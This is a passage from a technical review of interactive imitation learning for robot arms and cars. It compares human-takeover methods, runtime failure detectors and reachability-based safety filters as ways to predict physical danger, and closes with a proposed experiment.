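*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a real arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the workspace. Each plan covers 1.5 seconds, and the robot carries out the first half-second before the policy makes a new one. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and guides the arm with a hand controller. The headset keeps showing what the policy would do, which helps the operator decide when to let go.

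The computer pairs each rejected plan with the movement the robot made instead from the same state. This avoids the outdated labels in Cai and colleagues' method, but the policy gets no training in the states the rejected plans would have reached.

The tasks included folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five correction episodes for each condition, a diffusion policy averaged 70.3% success with the preview-based method, compared with 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a vision-language-action policy, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. The methods differed in both the timing of the takeovers and the training that followed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preview alone.

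Jiang and colleagues also found that policies trained on early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. When operators step in only after an error, much of the data shows the arm recovering, and the policy may learn to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. Early takeovers should keep the arm out of some harmful states, but the drop in unnecessary recoveries doesn't show that there were fewer collisions. Early corrections also contain fewer examples of real recoveries. Jiang and colleagues accept that these can be valuable, since the finished policy will need to recover if it makes a mistake with nobody watching.

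### Collecting failures and saving effort

Larchenko wanted examples of recovering from mistakes because the organisers' demonstrations for his competition, the LeHome Challenge 2026, showed only clean folds. He let the policy work until it began to fail, corrected it by remote control, then returned control to it. He also chose difficult starting positions, deliberately increasing the time the robot spent near failure. This was reasonable for small robot arms handling children's clothes, but it would be dangerous with a fast car.

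The policy came second in the real-robot final with 865 points, against 895 for the winner. Larchenko counts the takeovers among his most useful tools, but he ran no controlled comparison. He suspects that he focused too much on hard cases, since most garments in the final started in easier positions, and that more clean folds would have earned a higher score.

His experience also qualifies the claim that full control produces good labels, because their quality depends on the controls as well as the person using them. Episodes with corrections ran about twice as long as the organisers' demonstrations, so he had to speed them up for training. In the simulator, remote control was so awkward that by the time the system worked, the policy could fold better than he could.

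*Easy-IIL* is meant mainly to save human effort. A person demonstrates the task once, and a program adapts that demonstration to new object positions. The program supplies the remaining demonstrations and most of the corrections, which cuts the human operating work by a factor of nine to ten. During the learner's rollouts, the program takes over at random for short sequences of actions, with a probability that falls from round to round, as in DAgger. The person steps in only when the task is about to fail.

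Banning learner actions close to the target object prevents the unfinished policy from controlling the robot where precision matters most. In open space, however, the system adds random noise to the learner's actions so that the robot visits more varied states. The robot also enters the difficult area near the object under the control of a program that can make mistakes. In one rollout with a cup, the program lined up the gripper at a skewed angle, and the person had to take over to complete the grasp. Someone therefore has to keep watching, even though they rarely have to operate the arm.

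## Do distance and loss pick out physical danger?

SHIV, SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger flag a state as risky when the learner may act wrongly there, which doesn't necessarily make the state physically dangerous. In a dangerous state, something breaks or someone gets hurt, or nobody can prevent that any longer. Whether a wrong action does damage depends on how much room the robot has, how fast it is moving and what it might hit. Neither distance from the training data nor surrogate loss measures any of these. If the two tests still predict harm well, a computer can use them to guard the robot during learner rollouts. Otherwise, there is a stronger case for a human gate or for not letting the learner control the robot.

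Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of checking robot policies. They find that signals a policy already computes, such as its own uncertainty, are the easiest to obtain but only indirectly related to how well it does the task, because they describe the model. These signals are even less directly related to physical harm, because most failed tasks break nothing.

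### Where the tests and the danger come apart

| Situation | Distance from the data | Surrogate loss | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives through a gap with 10 cm to spare on each side, as it did in every demonstration | Low | Low | High |
| A robot enters a room with a new wall colour that does not change its actions | High | Low | Low |
| The supervisor passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the learner always goes left | Low | High | Low |
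| The learner matches the supervisor in 999 of 1,000 familiar states but fails to brake for a pedestrian in the last one | Low | Low on average | High |

Suppose the car's position in the narrow gap varies around the intended line with a standard deviation of 4 cm. It then touches one side about once in 80 passes. With a metre to spare, it would practically never touch anything, although its steering loss could be the same in both places.

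A safe policy can even have a higher loss than one that crashes. In the earlier fork example, the policy that drives straight into the divider has a squared loss of 400 on every demonstration. The safe policy, which always goes left, has a loss of 0 on half of the demonstrations and 1,600 on the rest, for an average of 800.

A new colour is harmless only if the policy can still do the task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill with white and grey towels. When they gave it a green towel, it sometimes succeeded but typically failed. A large distance from the training data means that nobody has tested the policy in such a state, so it could succeed or fail there.

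Distance from the training data can indicate danger only while dangerous states are rare in that data. Interactive training makes them more common because it is designed to add labels from states where the learner goes wrong. In the lane example, the rollout that left the road added labelled states up to 1.29 m from the centre. After that round, a distance test would classify an offset of 1.2 m as familiar, even though a car drifting outwards at the same rate passes its point of no return at about 1.05 m.

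### A threshold learned from human takeovers

Kelly and colleagues tested the link with crashes as the outcome. As in EnsembleDAgger, their learner is an ensemble of neural networks, and doubt measures how much the networks disagree. To calculate it, they square the variances for steering and speed, add them, and take the square root. Variances of 3 and 4, in scaled units, give a doubt of 5.

Whenever the human driver took over during training, the computer recorded the doubt at that moment. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of these records. Kelly and colleagues left out the earlier records because policies from later rounds are more like the finished one.

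They then started the finished policy in simulated states on both sides of the threshold. To keep the two groups similar, they used only states with speeds of 4 to 5 m/s and headings within 15 degrees of straight ahead, among other conditions.

| | Starts with doubt below the threshold | Starts with doubt above it |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Road departures per kilometre | 0.6 | 12.1 |
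| Average length of a departure | 1.6 s | 3.7 s |

The collision rate was about 12 times as high when doubt was above the threshold as when it was below, and the road-departure rate was about 20 times as high. High doubt therefore did indicate a higher risk of crashing in this simulator. But doubt may have risen simply because the car was close to something, since the learner's inputs included the car's distances to the lane edges and obstacles. Kelly and colleagues did not compare doubt with a rule based on those distances. The results might also differ for a policy that sees only camera images.

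Some details of the test are also unclear. The published range of starting positions is 12 m wide, twice the width of the two-lane road. Unless that is a misprint, some starts were off the road, where a high departure rate would be expected. Kelly and colleagues also don't report how many crashes the rates are based on. Below the threshold, the collision and departure rates are the same to three digits, possibly because both come from the same few events.

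The experiment compares starting states, so it doesn't measure how long before a crash doubt would have risen. It also covers only one finished policy on one task, but a gate has to work on every unfinished policy during training. Because the threshold is an average, doubt was probably below it in about half of the late takeovers. An automatic gate with the same threshold would not have triggered at those moments, even though a driver thought the car was unsafe.

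In a second test, Kelly and colleagues used doubt to map the road around the car and checked whether the high-doubt areas matched the obstacles and the land beyond the road edges. Across 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best possible, but raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas appear safe. They note that free space only approximates safety, because the car can be in free space and still be unable to avoid a collision.

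### Detecting failures while a policy runs

More recent evidence comes from programs that monitor a trained policy and predict whether it will fail. These studies have larger samples and newer policies than Kelly and colleagues used, but they measure task failure, so a robot that runs out of time counts the same as one that knocks a block off the table. They also have no supervisor whose actions could be compared with the policy's, so surrogate loss is not available. The nearest substitutes are signals from the policy's own actions.

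In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of signal on the same rollouts, in three simulated tasks and two real ones. To measure novelty, they trained one neural network on observations from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another, randomly initialised network. The two networks' outputs differ more on observations unlike those in the training runs.

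To measure action uncertainty, they drew many movement plans from the policy for the same moment, sorted the predicted gripper positions into small cells and calculated the entropy, which reflects how widely the plans scatter. If 16 of 32 plans go left round an obstacle and 16 go right, and each group fits in one cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 end in different cells, it is 5 bits. The entropy therefore stays low when the plans split between two good routes, which avoids the weakness of doubt gates based on variance.

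The table gives averages over the five tasks. The last column is the time from the start of the run to the alarm, as a share of the longest run allowed.

| Signal | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged by mistake | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar observations | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| Novelty, from the two networks | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Density of familiar observations | 55% | 16% | 35% |
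| Disagreement between successive plans | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| Scatter of the plans (entropy) | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| Novelty and entropy both high | 92% | 35% | 30% |

Requiring both signals to be high removed many false alarms and missed few failures. Römer and colleagues tuned each signal's settings on these same tasks, so results on a new task would probably be worse. If a failure could endanger people or expensive equipment, they suggest sounding the alarm when either signal is high. With their best version of that rule, the alarm came earlier, at 20% of the longest run, but it also went off in 57% of the successful runs.

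False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail. At the combined signal's rates, the computer flags about 9 of the 10 failures and about 32 of the 90 successes, so fewer than one alarm in four precedes a failure. If one failure in ten damages something, about one alarm in 44 precedes damage.

The same experiments show that novelty and failure are only loosely connected. When Römer and colleagues changed the blocks' sizes and the boxes' positions in the block-sorting simulation, the policy still succeeded in 57% of runs. In another task, pushing a T-shaped object into place, the policy failed in 60% of runs in familiar conditions.

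### Whether the warning comes in time

An alarm early in a run may still come after the mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds that a program can achieve a very low average detection time by flagging hardly any runs, or by flagging all of them at the first step. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one signal detected failures early but less accurately than a second signal, and only the two combined were reliable across tasks.

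Some alarms sound only after something has already gone wrong. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, the alarm sounded as a part slipped out of the gripper. When they tested the signal that compares successive plans, the alarm usually came after an average successful run would have finished.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured the timing of alarms relative to the failure. They used an AI model to mark, in video of each failed run, the first moment when the mistake was apparent or a person would have taken over. They then averaged the share of failures flagged by that moment across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect alarm scores 100 on this measure, and one that flags runs at random, always at the first step, scores 20.

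| Signal | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, tasks needing a new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, adjusted for the spread of the data | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 68.5 | 19.0 | 45.1 | 8.3 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 24.6 | 21.5 | – | – |
| Failure predictor trained on whole failed runs | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
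| Failure predictor trained on the time before the failure | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |

Distance did as well as the trained predictors on familiar tasks but no better than random flagging on new ones, even though it drew on examples of failure. The distances in this study measured how much closer the policy's internal state was to recorded failures than to recorded successes, so they were not pure novelty scores. The trained predictors carried over to new tasks better in simulation, but on the real robot they barely beat random flagging on such tasks.

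The scoring is also lenient about timing, because an alarm at the moment of failure counts as a success even though it comes too late for anyone to act on. In the main simulation the signal updated every 0.4 seconds, long enough for the car in the lane example to cover four of its ten steps to the road edge.

### Thresholds in new settings

Xu and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms, though the limit may not hold in new settings. With the best signal in each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so an alarm that always sounds scores 50%. These averages are higher than an engineer could expect from one signal chosen in advance, because they picked the best signal after seeing the results.

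On the real robots, most signals did worse when Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions but kept the thresholds from familiar settings. Some flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues think some of these alarms were not entirely false, because many of the successful runs were slow or jerky. Setting new thresholds with successful runs from the changed setting helped, but someone first has to collect those runs with a policy that may fail there.

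Podolinsky and colleagues set limits on both missed failures and false alarms. Their procedure gives no threshold if the data cannot support both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials, depending on the limits. In the trials where it did give one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those trials. Even the lack of a threshold is useful, since it warns the engineer before the robot moves. But the procedure needs recorded failures, which the alarm is meant to prevent on a real machine.

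### Calculating the harm instead

The alternative is to calculate whether the robot can still avoid harm. This is called *reachability analysis*, and Derajić trained neural networks to approximate it. A *safety filter* runs such a calculation on every command from the learner. If the robot could still avoid harm after carrying out the command, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer command.

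In the lane example, the filter would steer the car back at 0.90 m from the centre, because the learner's next command would take it past the point of no return. This decision doesn't depend on whether the state is familiar or what the supervisor would have done. The filter would also handle the narrow gap and the new wall colour correctly, provided its sensors could measure the gap.

The calculation is reliable only if its model is accurate. In this example, it assumes that hard steering slows the sideways motion by 4 m/s². If the road is wet and the true figure is 2 m/s², the car needs 0.67 m to stop the drift but has only 0.60 m, so it leaves the road even though the filter worked as designed. Wan and colleagues note that formal checks in general can give guarantees only if the safety condition, the measured state and the model of motion are all accurate.

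| Approach | What it works out | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability check | Whether any state the robot could reach on a planned path overlaps an obstacle | A model of the robot's motion, a limit on how far it strays from the plan, and the positions and possible movements of obstacles |
| Invariance certificate | A set of states that the robot can always stay inside | A model that holds throughout that set, limits on the motors and disturbances, and a formula for harm |
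| Fixed physical limits | Whether tilt, force or speed has passed a set value | Reliable sensors, and limits strict enough to leave time to react |
| Trained damage predictor | The chance of damage from the current state | Many recorded examples of damage, or a simulator that produces realistic ones |

Much of this information is hard to get for a robot arm that handles objects. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A filter that uses only positions would let an arm squeeze a glass until the glass broke. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, and someone has to state those limits before using any of these methods.

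Rough models can also fail in practice, as Ciftci and colleagues found when they used one to decide when to override a real quadrotor. Learned estimates, such as ThriftyDAgger's predicted chance of success, need no such model, but they don't distinguish damage from other kinds of failure.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares distance, loss and a physical model as predictors of damage during interactive training. Laskey's comparison for SHIV, for example, counted missed states in which the learner was likely to err, not crashes. A simulator with realistic contact forces would allow a direct test:

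1. Define damage in advance, for example as a contact force above what the gripper can withstand, and record it separately from task failure.
2. Train a policy with DAgger over several rounds and let the learner act throughout. A takeover would hide what the learner was about to do.
3. At every step, record the distance from the data, the doubt, the predicted loss, the estimated chance of success and the margin from a reachability calculation. Also record a simple baseline that uses only speed and clearance.
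4. After each run that ends in damage, reload its saved states and let a capable supervisor take over from each one. The last state from which the supervisor prevents the damage is the deadline for a warning.
5. Use separate runs to set the thresholds so that every signal gives the same number of false alarms per hour. Then count how often each signal gives a warning at least one second before the deadline.

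The tasks should include narrow gaps, harmless changes of appearance, obstacles with two good routes, and rare situations in which one wrong action is fatal. Results should be reported separately for each round, since every round changes which states are familiar. If a signal detects all of 59 independent damaging runs, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of such runs.

Distance and loss would pass the test if they gave more timely warnings than speed and clearance alone, including in the narrow gaps. If they predicted only task failure, they would still help decide which states need labels, but an engineer should not rely on them to protect the robot. A smaller trial on cheap, padded robots could then check whether the signals rank in the same order on real hardware.
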